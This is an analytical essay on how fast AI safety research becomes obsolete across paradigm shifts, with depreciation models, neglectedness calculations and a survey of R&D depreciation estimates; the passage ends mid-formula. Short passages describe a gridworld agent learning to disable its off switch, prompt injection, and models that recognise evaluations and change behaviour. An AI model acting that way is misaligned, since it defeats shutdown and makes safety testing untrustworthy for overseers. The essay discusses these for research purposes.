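# How Fast AI Safety Research Becomes Obsolete When Machine Learning Changes

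## Safety research, machine learning paradigms and logarithmic returns

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) described a nascent field without general agreement on its research problems. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and sorted the work into four areas: assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, controlling it after release, and preparing society for failures that still occur.

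Researchers do most AI safety work on the systems of their day, which have changed twice in about ten years. A safety experiment from 2017 typically concerns a program that learned to play a game. One from 2022 concerns a language model that answers questions, and one from 2026 may concern an agent that operates software by itself for hours. How useful the older work still is matters to researchers. It also matters to funders, because a popular rule for choosing between causes rests on the assumption that past effort keeps its value.

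### What safety research produces

Safety research produces problem statements, methods for solving those problems, tools, measurements, and people who know how to do the work. We have no reason to expect these to age at the same speed. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) is a useful example because it includes nearly all of them.

Leike and his colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, built a set of simple worlds, each a board of at most ten by ten cells on which a learning agent moves one cell at a time and collects reward. Each world isolates one of eight safety problems. In the off-switch world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. On the way, it passes through a corridor cell that, half the time, freezes it until the episode ends. A button a few steps out of the way disables the freeze. The agent earns the most by pressing the button, but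 a designer who needs a working off switch wants the agent to leave it alone. Every world therefore also has a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it did what the designers intended. The researchers tested two standard learning agents on the worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward, and both did badly wherever the hidden score differed from it.

The paper provides eight problem statements, an open-source tool and a set of measurements. It also surveys methods, including a 2016 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong to override the agent's actions during an interruption instead of freezing it. With this method, agents that use the Q-learning algorithm neither seek nor avoid interruptions. Agents that use policy gradients, another family of algorithms, need a modification first, and it does not always work. The paper's first author, Jan Leike, now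 leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

### Three kinds of system

A machine learning paradigm is the dominant way of building and using AI systems in a given period. This technological notion is weaker than the historian Thomas Kuhn's scientific paradigm, which involves a whole community's shared sense of what counts as a problem and as an answer. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides the succession of dominant paradigms into the eras of simulation, human data and experience. Silver and Sutton both made their names in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, and their chronology tracks how much of the field's effort went to it. Their history is partisan, but its turning points are not much disputed.

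Until about 2019, safety experiments mainly studied reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn reward in a game or simulated world. Such agents matched or beat people at Go, chess, poker, Atari games and StarCraft II. Silver and Sutton concede that they did not move from closed problems with exactly defined rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. The off-switch world is fairly typical of the safety work on these agents.

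Pretrained language models came next. Developers first train them to predict large amounts of text and then adjust them to follow instructions. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* dates the start of this era to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Safety work changed too. Anthropic, for instance, guides Claude with a constitution, a document of written principles. As Transformer points out, written principles can only guide a model that already understands notions such as "helpful" and "harmless". The agent on the ten-by-ten board had no such understanding, so a constitution could not have guided it.

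Since late 2024 the dominant system has been the reasoning agent, a language model trained further with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of steps and use tools. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that every major general-purpose model now gets this kind of training, and that reasoning models had gone from a recent development to background infrastructure since January. Agents can also fail in new ways. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent carries them out. Casper and Mindermann list defences against this among their priorities for agents, along with confining agents to controlled environments and monitoring them in real time so that someone can intervene.

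Reasoning agents draw heavily on both earlier paradigms. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, interest in reinforcement learning peaked around AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 board-game program, then fell, and returned with AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems. Some knowledge that looked dated in 2021 is therefore useful again, which makes it hard to describe obsolescence with a single yearly rate of loss.

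### Neglectedness and the logarithmic law

People who want to do as much good as possible with a career or a donation often compare problems by three factors. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines these as scale (how much good solving the problem would do), solvability (what fraction of the problem a doubling of effort would solve) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem gets). The product of the three is the good that one more person or dollar would do. Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. For example, mass immunisation of children is an extremely effective way to improve health, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor can probably do more good elsewhere.

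80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically as a field grows, meaning that each doubling of effort yields about the same further benefit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made the theoretical case for this in a series of posts in 2014 and 2015, and named it the law of logarithmic returns.

He treats a field as a collection of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work it takes) and a benefit (the value of having the answer). In his model, difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and have no significant correlation with benefits. No single discovery dwarfs the others, and the problems are one-off and not too similar.

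Now suppose researchers do the easiest problems first, in a field with ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. The easiest batch takes 10 researcher-years in all, the middle batch 100 and the hardest 1,000. Because benefit is unrelated to difficulty, each batch yields about the same benefit, but takes ten times as much work as the one before. By the same reasoning, each doubling of total effort adds about as much benefit as the last.

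Nobody knows every problem's difficulty in advance, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two extremes. Researchers who knew everything would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort, and the logarithmic pattern still appears over a central range. Researchers who knew nothing would work on every problem at once, and returns would fall somewhat more slowly. In one of his spreadsheet models, with 100 equally valuable problems each 5% harder than the one before, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of total effort cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic law. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9. He suspects the discrepancy is an artefact because it arises from the model field running out of problems, whereas real fields usually gain questions as people work on them.

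The law is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field, as Cotton-Barratt (2015) acknowledges in *The law of logarithmic returns*, and AI safety was near its beginning not long ago. The evidence also comes from areas not much like AI safety. Cotton-Barratt looked for the pattern in drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the historical progress of research.

The value of one more unit of effort follows in two lines. Write z for cumulative effort, all the work that people have ever put into the field, and b for the benefit of each doubling. Then

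total benefit = b · log₂(z) + a constant,

value of one more unit = b / (z · ln 2).

Since b and ln 2 are fixed, the value of the next unit is proportional to 1/z. A field with 1,000 researcher-years of past work needs 1,000 more to double, and a field with 10,000 needs 10,000 more for the same gain, so the next researcher-year does a tenth as much good in the larger field.

A single problem of unknown difficulty gives nearly the same answer. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) considers cases where nobody can say even roughly how hard a problem is, and spreads the probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, up to some highest plausible difficulty y. If z units of work have not solved the problem, the chance that the next unit will is 1/(z · ln(y/z)). The logarithm changes slowly, so this chance is again roughly proportional to 1/z. The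 resulting formula closely resembles the three-factor framework, with 1/z in place of neglectedness, and suggests that solvability varies less between problems than people suppose. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) develops that point, which leaves scale and neglectedness to decide most comparisons.

Cotton-Barratt measures neglectedness by all past effort on a problem, while 80,000 Hours measures it by how many people or dollars the problem gets now. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, lists two other definitions. The first two measures are easy to convert into each other when effort grows at a steady rate. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, a field whose spending grows 10% a year has spent about eleven times its current annual budget over its whole history, while a field that grows 50% a year has spent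 only three times its budget. Two fields with equal budgets today can therefore differ almost fourfold in cumulative effort.

### Solved problems that do not stay solved

The argument holds only if a solved problem stays solved. Cotton-Barratt states part of this condition when he limits himself to problems that "we only need to solve once" and counts the benefit of a solution as a stream that continues into the future whenever anyone uses it. He also notes an exception, a cipher that somebody breaks to read one message with techniques that will never be useful again. He does not mention that the solution has to keep working as the world changes.

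In the formula, a researcher-year from 2016 and one from 2026 add equally to z, which assumes that research keeps its value. That assumption is very safe for a theorem, but much less safe for a method that makes the learning agents of 2017 leave an off switch alone. Jon Gauthier raised a similar worry about safety research in a 2018 essay. Economists who study industrial research instead use a research stock that grows with each year's new effort and loses a share of its value every year.

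Research can become obsolete because the problem it addresses disappears, because the problem remains but the solution stops working, or because a better solution replaces it. In each case, the knowledge still exists but circumstances have changed. Forgetting, which happens as people leave and records decay, is a separate kind of loss.

The safety problem that has come closest to disappearing is getting a machine to understand what people value. Transformer reports that in 2019 leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, debated whether anyone would ever manage it. The doubt made sense at the time. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and that kind of training offers no obvious way to teach ethics. Then developers began training models on enormous quantities of human writing, and the models gained a working grasp of human values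 from the text. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, gives this as one reason for his optimism. But a model can understand values without acting on them, so only part of the problem has disappeared. Leike also thinks researchers have so far been working "on easy mode", with models not yet really superhuman.

Developers who test a model before release rely on it behaving the same way afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can now tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, which Casper and Mindermann treat as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Developers need trustworthy tests as much as ever, but tests that a model can recognise no longer meet that need.

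"AI Safety Gridworlds" anticipated this well. In its absent-supervisor world, stepping on a certain cell is punished only when a supervisor is present, and the task is to build an agent that behaves the same either way. The agent is told explicitly whether the supervisor is there, whereas some current models work this out without being told. The problem is therefore more relevant than it was in 2017, though a developer would learn little about a current model by testing it in the gridworld. The interruption method has not stayed as relevant as the question it answers, because developers now train language models mostly with policy gradients, and the method needs modifying for that family of algorithms.

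Research is usually replaced by something better, which is the mildest way to become obsolete. Rainbow, one of the two agents in the gridworlds experiments, extends an earlier algorithm called DQN. DQN still works exactly as it did when DeepMind introduced it, but Rainbow gets higher scores on Atari games.

These losses affect the 1/z rule in different ways. If a solution fails, somebody has to redo the work, and the field is more neglected than its cumulative effort suggests. If a better solution replaces an old one, nobody has to redo anything. If a problem disappears, past work on it no longer counts towards the problems that remain, but there may also be less left to gain.

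How much of the value of AI safety research survives when the machine learning paradigm changes? If much of it is lost, can funders still judge how neglected the field is by adding up all past effort?

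## Logarithmic returns when the research stock loses value

Whether funders can judge a field by its past effort depends on how fast its research loses value and whether easy problems come back when old solutions stop working. A field whose solutions fail is more neglected than its history suggests only if the easy problems come back. Otherwise, it is as crowded as it looks, and its gains are also temporary.

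### The depreciating stock

Economists usually build research stocks with the perpetual inventory method, which Bitzer, of the Berlin research institute DIW, calls the state of the art. According to Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, most studies have subtracted a constant share of the stock each year, usually 15%.

In continuous time the method becomes

dS/dt = e − d·S,

where S is the research stock, e is effort per year and d is the depreciation rate. (The letter e always means effort here, and exp is the exponential function.) Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, use an equation of this kind to work out how fast philanthropists should spend on AI safety. One reason they give for the loss is that research can depreciate by "becoming less relevant over time as paradigms change". The formulas and worked numbers below are new calculations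 from the simpler equation, not published results, except where a source is named.

The continuous rate d differs slightly from the annual percentage loss. A stock that loses 15% in a year keeps 85%, so exp(−d) = 0.85 and d = −ln(0.85), or about 0.163. In general, d = −ln(1 − annual loss). At d = 0.15, a piece of work loses about 14% of its value in a year and half in 4.6 years. At d = 0.30, the annual loss is about 26% and the half-life is 2.3 years.

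Suppose a new field employs 100 researchers every year. At first the stock is small and loses little, so nearly all the new work adds to it. The losses grow with the stock until they cancel the new work, which happens when d·S = e. The stock therefore settles at S = e/d. On the way there, after t years,

S = (e/d) · (1 − exp(−d·t)).

| Years of work | Cumulative effort | Stock at d = 0.15 | Stock at d = 0.30 |
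| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 500 | 352 | 259 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 518 | 317 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 633 | 333 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 665 | 333 |

After 20 years the field has put in 2,000 researcher-years, of which about 633 are still in use at the lower depreciation rate and about 333 at the higher rate. Another 20 years of the same effort doubles the cumulative figure but adds 5% to the stock at the lower rate and almost nothing at the higher rate.

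Most of the remaining research stock comes from recent work. A researcher-year done at the end of the 20 years counts in full, while one done ten years earlier counts for exp(−1.5), or 0.22, at d = 0.15 and exp(−3), or 0.05, at d = 0.30. A plain sum of past effort would count them equally.

Fields rarely have constant effort, though. If effort grows at a steady rate g and has done so for a long time, then

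S = e/(g + d) and C = e/g,

where C is cumulative effort (the z of the logarithmic formula). The expression for C is Cotton-Barratt's, in continuous form. The surviving fraction S/C is g/(g + d), so a fast-growing field keeps more of its past, simply because more of its past is recent. Cook and Corlouer guess that spending on AI safety research has grown by 25% a year since 2005, which makes g about 0.22. At that pace the stock is 60% of cumulative effort when d = 0.15 and 43% when d = 0.30. The field with constant effort kept only 32% and 17% after 20 years.

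### Do the easy problems come back?

The argument for logarithmic returns is that people solve the easy problems first, so each further gain takes more effort. Depreciation removes solutions, but the equation for S does not determine whether the next solution then becomes easy to find again. With k = b/ln 2, the total benefit under the ordinary logarithmic law is k·ln C, and one more unit of effort adds k/C.

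If easy problems return as old solutions fail, the benefit of research is k·ln S, where S is the stock of research that still has value. Under constant effort, the benefit levels off at k·ln(e/d), where e is annual effort and d is the rate at which the stock loses value. The only way to raise that plateau is to raise annual effort permanently. Doubling annual effort eventually yields the same gain as doubling cumulative effort would if research kept its value.

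If effort in a replenishing field grows steadily, S and C both grow at the rate g, so benefit rises by k·g every year with or without depreciation. Depreciation lowers the level of benefit by a constant k·ln((g + d)/g). At 25% annual growth, this gap is about three quarters of a doubling when d = 0.15 and a little over one doubling when d = 0.30.

Growth economics offers some support for this picture. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of estimating the Jones law of motion, a standard equation for how research raises productivity. With A for the level of productivity and e for research effort, it is

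(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · e^λ / A^β.

A larger β means that progress slows more sharply as productivity rises. The exponent λ determines whether twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and θ is a constant. The equation has no depreciation term. When λ = 1, its solution is A^β = βθ·C plus a constant, where C is cumulative effort, so ln A rises by the same amount with each doubling of C, as in the logarithmic law.

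If productivity also decays at rate d, then A^β/(βθ) obeys exactly the equation for the research stock, with depreciation rate βd, and ln A is a linear function of the logarithm of that stock. This is a replenishing field, because difficulty in the Jones law depends on the present level of productivity, so lost ground takes as much research to regain as it took to gain. The match is exact only for λ = 1, but a meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers at any one time.

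In a depleting field, solutions decay but the easy problems do not come back. Write V for the value of the solutions that still work. Then

dV/dt = k·e/C − d·V.

New solutions still arrive at the logarithmic rate, which depends on all the work the field has ever done, while existing solutions fail at rate d. Suppose effort is constant and one year of work is already complete, since the logarithm needs a starting point above zero. At d = 0.15, V peaks at 1.13k in about the sixth year and falls to 0.55k by year 20. At d = 0.30, it peaks at 0.83k in about the fourth year and falls to 0.21k by year 20. Without depreciation, V would be 3.0k by year 20 and still rising. V declines because new solutions arrive ever more slowly and soon cannot make up for the failures.

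Growing effort only stops V from declining, because when e/C is constant at g, V settles at k·g/d. For 25% annual growth, that is about 1.5k at the lower depreciation rate and 0.74k at the higher one. Ten more years of that growth would raise annual effort more than ninefold and leave V unchanged.

Obsolescence raises the estimate of neglectedness for a replenishing field and lowers it for a depleting one. If the field with 2,000 researcher-years behind it is replenishing, one more unit of work adds k/S, which is 3.2 times as much as the cumulative figure implies at d = 0.15 and 6 times as much at d = 0.30. If it is depleting, one more unit still adds k/C, but most of that gain is gone ten years later. A funder therefore can't conclude from rapid obsolescence alone that safety research deserves more money or less.

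AI safety probably falls between a field that keeps gaining easy problems and one that uses them up. A new kind of system brings new problems, some of them presumably easy at first, which fits Cotton-Barratt's observation that fields tend to gain questions. Prompt injection, for instance, hardly arises for an agent on a ten-by-ten board. But some old problems have come back harder, as the gridworlds' absent-supervisor problem did once models could recognise a test. AI safety may be closer to a replenishing field just after a shift than it is several years later.

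### Losing many years of work at once

A constant rate suits slow obsolescence but poorly describes a paradigm shift, in which a large part of the stock may lose its value within a year or two. A better model adds e to the stock each year and, at random moments, multiplies the stock by s, the share that survives. Mathematicians call this a growth-collapse process, or an additive-increase and multiplicative-decrease process, and use it to model, for example, populations that suffer occasional mild catastrophes. *Unified approach for solving exit problems for additive-increase and multiplicative-decrease processes* (2021) treats the case in which the drops occur independently at a fixed average rate.

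Let m be the mean interval between shifts. On average the stock loses a fraction 1 − s every m years, so its expected value obeys the earlier equation with

d = (1 − s)/m.

Two paradigm shifts in about ten years suggest m = 5. If half the stock survives each shift, the equivalent d is 0.10. If a quarter survives, it is 0.15, the smaller of the two rates in the examples. If nothing survived, d would be only 0.20. To reach 0.30, shifts would have to come more often than every three and a half years, or research would have to lose value between shifts as well.

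Two shifts provide little evidence about the mean interval between shifts. Assuming that shifts arrive at random, a standard 95% confidence interval for that mean runs from about 1.4 to 41 years.

A typical ten-year-old paper also keeps much less of its value than the average suggests. With m = 5 and s = 0.25, a piece of research keeps an expected 22% of its value after ten years, the same as under smooth decay at d = 0.15. But there is a 14% chance that no shift has happened and the work keeps its full value, and a 27% chance of one shift, which leaves a quarter. In the remaining 59% of cases, two or more shifts have happened and at most about 6% of the value is left. The average is higher because there are occasionally long gaps between shifts.

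The value of new work also depends on its timing. In a replenishing field, a shift that leaves a quarter of the stock makes the next unit of work four times as valuable as it was just before the shift. The field also loses two doublings of benefit. In a depleting field the loss is similar, but the next unit of work is no more valuable than before.

### General and paradigm-bound research

Using a single surviving share treats all research alike. Suppose a fifth of the effort goes into general work that never loses its value (perhaps problem statements or some theory) and the rest into paradigm-bound work that depreciates at d = 0.30. With 100 researcher-years of effort a year, after 20 years the general stock is 400 researcher-years and the paradigm-bound stock is 266. General work then makes up 60% of the remaining stock, rising to 75% after 40 years.

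The stock as a whole loses value at an average of 12% a year after 20 years and 7.5% a year after 40. Neither kind of research has changed, but the durable part makes up more of the total. A value of d measured in a young field will therefore tend to overstate how fast the same field loses value when it is old. The durable part also raises the share of the stock that survives a shift. If a shift comes after 20 years and only a tenth of the paradigm-bound work survives, the field described above still keeps 64% of its stock.

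General work usually helps less with current systems than paradigm-bound work does. Suppose a unit of general work is initially worth a fraction q of a unit of paradigm-bound work, but depreciates at 0.03 per year rather than 0.30. It becomes more valuable than the paradigm-bound work after ln(1/q)/0.27 years, which is about two and a half years if it starts out half as useful and eight and a half if it starts out a tenth as useful.

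Cook and Corlouer make a similar division in an alternative version of their model. A funder holds a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge, and can spend it on things that depreciate, such as implementing safety ideas on current systems. They set the depreciation rate of this direct work at 0.5, so about 37% of it is still useful after two years. In their main model, where the research stock includes skilled researchers as well as technical knowledge, the rate is only 0.03.

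### Annual spending or cumulative effort

Neglectedness is useful only as a guide to what one more unit of effort would achieve. Oesterheld argues that this is hard to estimate from current spending, because curves of diminishing returns can differ in scale and shape. Spending may also be the wrong variable for the curve's horizontal axis, partly because research depreciates.

In a replenishing field with steady growth, the right measure of crowding is S = e/(g + d), where e is annual spending, g is its growth rate and d is the depreciation rate. When d is much larger than g, S is close to e/d, so fields with the same depreciation rate can be compared by their annual spending. S approaches cumulative effort, e/g, when g is much larger than d.

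At intermediate depreciation rates, neither annual spending nor cumulative effort measures crowdedness exactly, but we can calculate which is closer. Take two fields with equal annual budgets, one growing at 0.10 a year and the other at 0.40. They are equally crowded by annual spending, but the slow-growing field is four times as crowded by cumulative effort. If the depreciation rate d is 0.15, the slow-growing field's stock is actually 2.2 times the other's, so annual spending is off by a factor of 2.2 and cumulative effort by 1.8. If d is 0.30, the true ratio is 1.75, so annual spending is off by 1.75 and cumulative effort by 2.3. The two measures are equally far off when d equals the geometric mean of the growth rates, which is 0.20 here. Above that point, annual spending is the better measure, whatever the two budgets are.

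The rule holds only if both fields depreciate at the same rate. A branch of mathematics and a branch of AI safety may have the same budget, growing at 0.10 a year, but if the mathematics depreciates at 0.02 a year and the safety research at 0.30, the mathematics stock is 3.3 times as large. People use neglectedness most when comparing causes, and those comparisons need a separate d for each field.

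Growth rates are also less certain than they look. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, a narrow count of inputs often grows far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. For AI safety, a narrow count could include only people who call their work safety research, while a broad one could add everyone who works on making models reliable. The narrow count might well give a larger g, which would support a case for cumulative effort.

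Annual spending can be the right measure even when nothing depreciates. Cotton-Barratt found that the right measure depends on whether others are also funding the problem. For a sole funder, who can spend now or next year, the value of more work is proportional to 1/C. If others will keep funding the problem regardless, an extra dollar mostly brings the solution forward, by 1/R of a year when the others spend R dollars in the year of the solution. If funding grows steadily, the benefit is then roughly proportional to one over current annual spending.

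Something close to this holds for a replenishing field too, if people enjoy its benefits year after year. Add one unit of work now. After t years exp(−d·t) of it remains, in a stock that has meanwhile grown by a factor of exp(g·t). Adding up its contribution to benefit over all future years gives k/(S·(g + d)), which is just k/e. The depreciation rate cancels. Faster decay shortens the life of the new work, but it also shrinks the stock that the work joins, and the two effects offset each other exactly. (Discounting the future spoils the exact result.)

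The depreciation rate therefore matters most to funders who care about the state of a field at a particular date. Many people who work on AI safety do, because they want the field to be ready when very powerful AI arrives.

### When to do the work

Toby Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, took up this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and the best ways to deal with it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might later find that AI was not the most important risk, that this was not the critical part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

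Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He cites a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. On that basis, he puts most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. If "later" means about then, and value is lost at a constant proportional rate, a tenth corresponds to a d of 0.066 to 0.092. Only part of that loss comes from knowledge becoming obsolete. The rest comes from choosing the wrong risk, duplicating other people's work, or lacking tools that somebody will build later.

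Nearsightedness is not a reason to do nothing, because other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. Ord names four considerations:

- Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement, such as education or a better-run organisation, pays off for longer if it starts earlier. He counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep, which in the terms used here means those with a low d.
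- Growth multiplies later effort. An hour of movement building early on could produce a hundred extra hours later.
- Some research has to proceed in stages, so it needs an early start. Ord is least certain of this one, and the business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most.

He suggests that labour spent on growing the field or improving its direction could be worth ten times as much now as later, while specific research could be worth only a tenth as much. The value of a year's work could therefore differ a hundredfold depending on which kind it is. He wanted meta-level work (on the field's direction and size) over the following decade, and more object-level research (on the risks themselves) after that.

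Again, how much depreciation strengthens the case for waiting depends on whether the easy problems come back. The table uses the field with 2,000 researcher-years behind it and 100 more each year, with a deadline ten years away. It shows how much an extra unit of work done today adds by the deadline, relative to what it would add if research kept its value.

| Depreciation rate | Replenishing field | Depleting field |
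| --- | --- | --- |
| d = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d = 0.15 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| d = 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.06 |

In the replenishing field, decay at d = 0.15 does not reduce the value of extra work, because although only 22% of that work is left by the deadline, the stock it joins is correspondingly small. In the depleting field, the same rate removes nine tenths of the value. At d = 0.30 the extra work does slight harm there, because it uses up a relatively easy problem, its solution has mostly failed by the deadline, and later researchers have to start from harder problems. Real researchers could avoid this by leaving the most system-specific problems until close to the deadline, which is more or less what Ord recommends.

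In reply, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive favours early work. If it arrives in ten years rather than 50, fewer people will have had time to work on the risk, so the work of each person who starts now counts for more. Ord added a note to his essay accepting this as a major further reason for early object-level work.

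Cotton-Barratt compared "AI soon", within 20 years of 2015, with "AI later", in the five decades after that. In his first model, the value of an extra unit of work on either scenario is

p · n / r,

where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant work done now will be to it, and r is the total of relevance-weighted resources that the problem will have received by the time anyone needs the solution. This already contains a depreciating stock. If relevance decays at a constant rate, r is the stock S at the deadline and n is exp(−d·T), where T is the number of years until then.

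He collected estimates from colleagues at the institute. By the median estimate, AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later scenario would have ten times the total resources. Multiplying these makes work on the soon scenario about three times as valuable. His second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that work today attracts later work, so that a 1% increase in the total ever done remains a 1% increase permanently. Under that model, work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two, and warned that both results depended considerably on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

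The middles of his two periods are 10 and 45 years ahead, so an estimate of 1.5 for relative relevance implies that d is only about 0.012. The five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 3, and even 3 implies a d of just 0.03. The estimate of 0.5 would mean that research becomes more relevant with age, but more likely the person who gave it had something other than depreciation in mind. At d = 0.15, relative relevance would be 190. With equal effort every year from the start, direct work on the soon scenario would then be about 54 times as valuable as direct work on the later one, even after allowing for the soon scenario's lower probability. With no depreciation, the two would be equally valuable. The estimators may have thought safety research far more durable than industrial research, but it seems more likely that they were not thinking about a yearly rate at all.

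The 0.03 in Cook and Corlouer's main model is also a guess, with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.20. They estimate that 1% to 30% of the research on the large language models of the time would still be useful if artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in all areas) did not arrive until 2050. They spread the loss over 38 years, although 2050 was 28 years away when they wrote. Spreading it over 28 years gives a d between 0.04 and 0.16, so their best guess is just below that range. The lower figure may be fair, since not all safety research was on language models.

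In the main model, where depreciation is slow, funders should mostly spend 5% to 35% of their capital a year, compared with the 3% at most that they were spending. In the alternative model, where direct work decays at 0.5, funders should save most of their capacity until around the time they expect powerful AI. If the median date is 2040 or 2050, that means putting no more than about 3% a year into things that depreciate. The models also differ in other ways, including how fast a funder's resources grow, so depreciation does not explain the whole difference in recommended spending. Cook, who supplied the parameter values, writes that he spent "at least five minutes" thinking about each, and for some he spent only that long.

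## Economists' estimates of how fast industrial research depreciates

Cook and Corlouer had to guess their depreciation rates, and the two they chose, 0.03 and 0.5, lead to very different advice. Economists have been trying to measure the rate for industrial research since the 1970s, mostly to work out what companies earn from it. Their estimates vary widely, and nearly all of them measure how quickly research stops making money for the company that paid for it, rather than how quickly it stops being useful.

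### Why nobody can observe the rate

Economists can use second-hand prices to estimate how fast delivery vans lose value, but research and development (R&D) has no second-hand market. Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, point out that firms develop most of it for their own use and hardly ever sell it to outsiders, so neither the research nor its output has a visible price. Research also loses value without wearing out. A chip design works as well in its tenth year as in its first, and it earns less only because competitors now have something similar or better.

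Another way to estimate depreciation is to look at how a firm's output or profit responds to its past research spending. This is difficult because most industries raise their research spending fairly smoothly. If spending e grows at a steady rate g and research depreciates at rate d, the research stock is e/(g + d), a fixed multiple of current spending whatever the value of d. A stock that decays fast but is very productive then fits the data as well as one that decays slowly and is less productive. To tell them apart, economists have to add assumptions, and those assumptions strongly affect the estimate.

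Mead (2007), in *R&D Depreciation Rates in the 2007 R&D Satellite Account*, reviewed the methods for estimating R&D depreciation and found none completely satisfactory. He did the review for the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts and needs a depreciation rate to count research as investment.

### Patents, output, earnings and share prices

The oldest method uses patent fees. In many countries, the owner of a patent must pay an annual fee to keep it in force, and the fee rises as the patent ages. A sensible owner pays as long as the patent brings in at least as much as the fee. Pakes and Schankerman (1984) recognized in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags* that the age at which owners stop paying is evidence of how fast revenue falls.

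They had figures for the share of patents of each age that owners renewed in the 1930s in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. (They dropped Germany, where the pattern of renewals suggested a different distribution of patent values.) Suppose that revenue falls at rate d, that fees rise at rate f, and that patent values follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few patents are worth a great deal and most are worth little. The share of patents still in force at age t is then proportional to

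exp(−β · (f + d) · t),

where β describes how rare the very valuable patents are. Fees rose by about 9% a year in the Netherlands and 14% in Switzerland, and the effect of such differences on renewals gave Pakes and Schankerman a β of 0.57. With β known, the overall decline in renewals gave a d of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.36. That is an annual loss of about 22%.

Until then, economists had assumed rates between 0.04 and 0.07, by loose analogy with machinery. Pakes and Schankerman checked their higher figure against a 1968 survey in which about 35 firms said how long their research lasted before it was "virtually obsolete". The average for new durable goods was nine years. If a product is virtually obsolete when it earns a tenth of its original revenue, a nine-year life implies a depreciation rate d of 0.26. If d were 0.05, products that firms called virtually obsolete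 would still have been earning 64% of their original revenue.

Patent renewals provide little evidence of how fast the most important inventions lose value, because renewal fees are low compared with the value of the best patents and owners always renew those. The renewal method also leaves out the many inventions that are never patented. These probably lose value faster than patented ones, since an owner has no reason to seek a patent unless it slows the loss of revenue. Later studies that refined the method estimated depreciation rates from 0.02 to 0.27, according to the survey of earlier work in *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017).

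The other traditional methods start from spending instead of patents. In the production-function approach, economists treat the research stock as an input, like labour or machinery, and estimate the depreciation rate along with each input's contribution to output. They often have to assume perfectly competitive markets, although firms do research largely to escape competition. In amortization models, they explain a firm's current earnings by its past research spending and infer how soon old spending stops contributing. This works only if operating income is a fair measure of what research brings in. In the market-value approach, they infer the worth of a firm's research from what investors pay for the whole firm, which requires investors to price it correctly.

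Hall estimated depreciation in two ways for the same large set of US manufacturing firms, using data from 1974 to 2003. Her estimates from production functions were near zero or even negative, and a negative rate would mean that research gains value with age. Her estimates from market values were 20% to 40%. Both calculations assumed that firms choose their research spending optimally.

### What a firm's spending implies

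Li, an economist at the BEA, and Hall, of the University of California at Berkeley, built a model that needs only two data series for each industry, research spending and sales. They reasoned that a firm will do less research if it expects that research to lose value quickly, so research spending is evidence of the depreciation rate firms expect.

In the model, a firm with sales q spends R on research this year. The research raises the firm's profit, as a share of sales, by

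r · (1 − exp(−R/c)).

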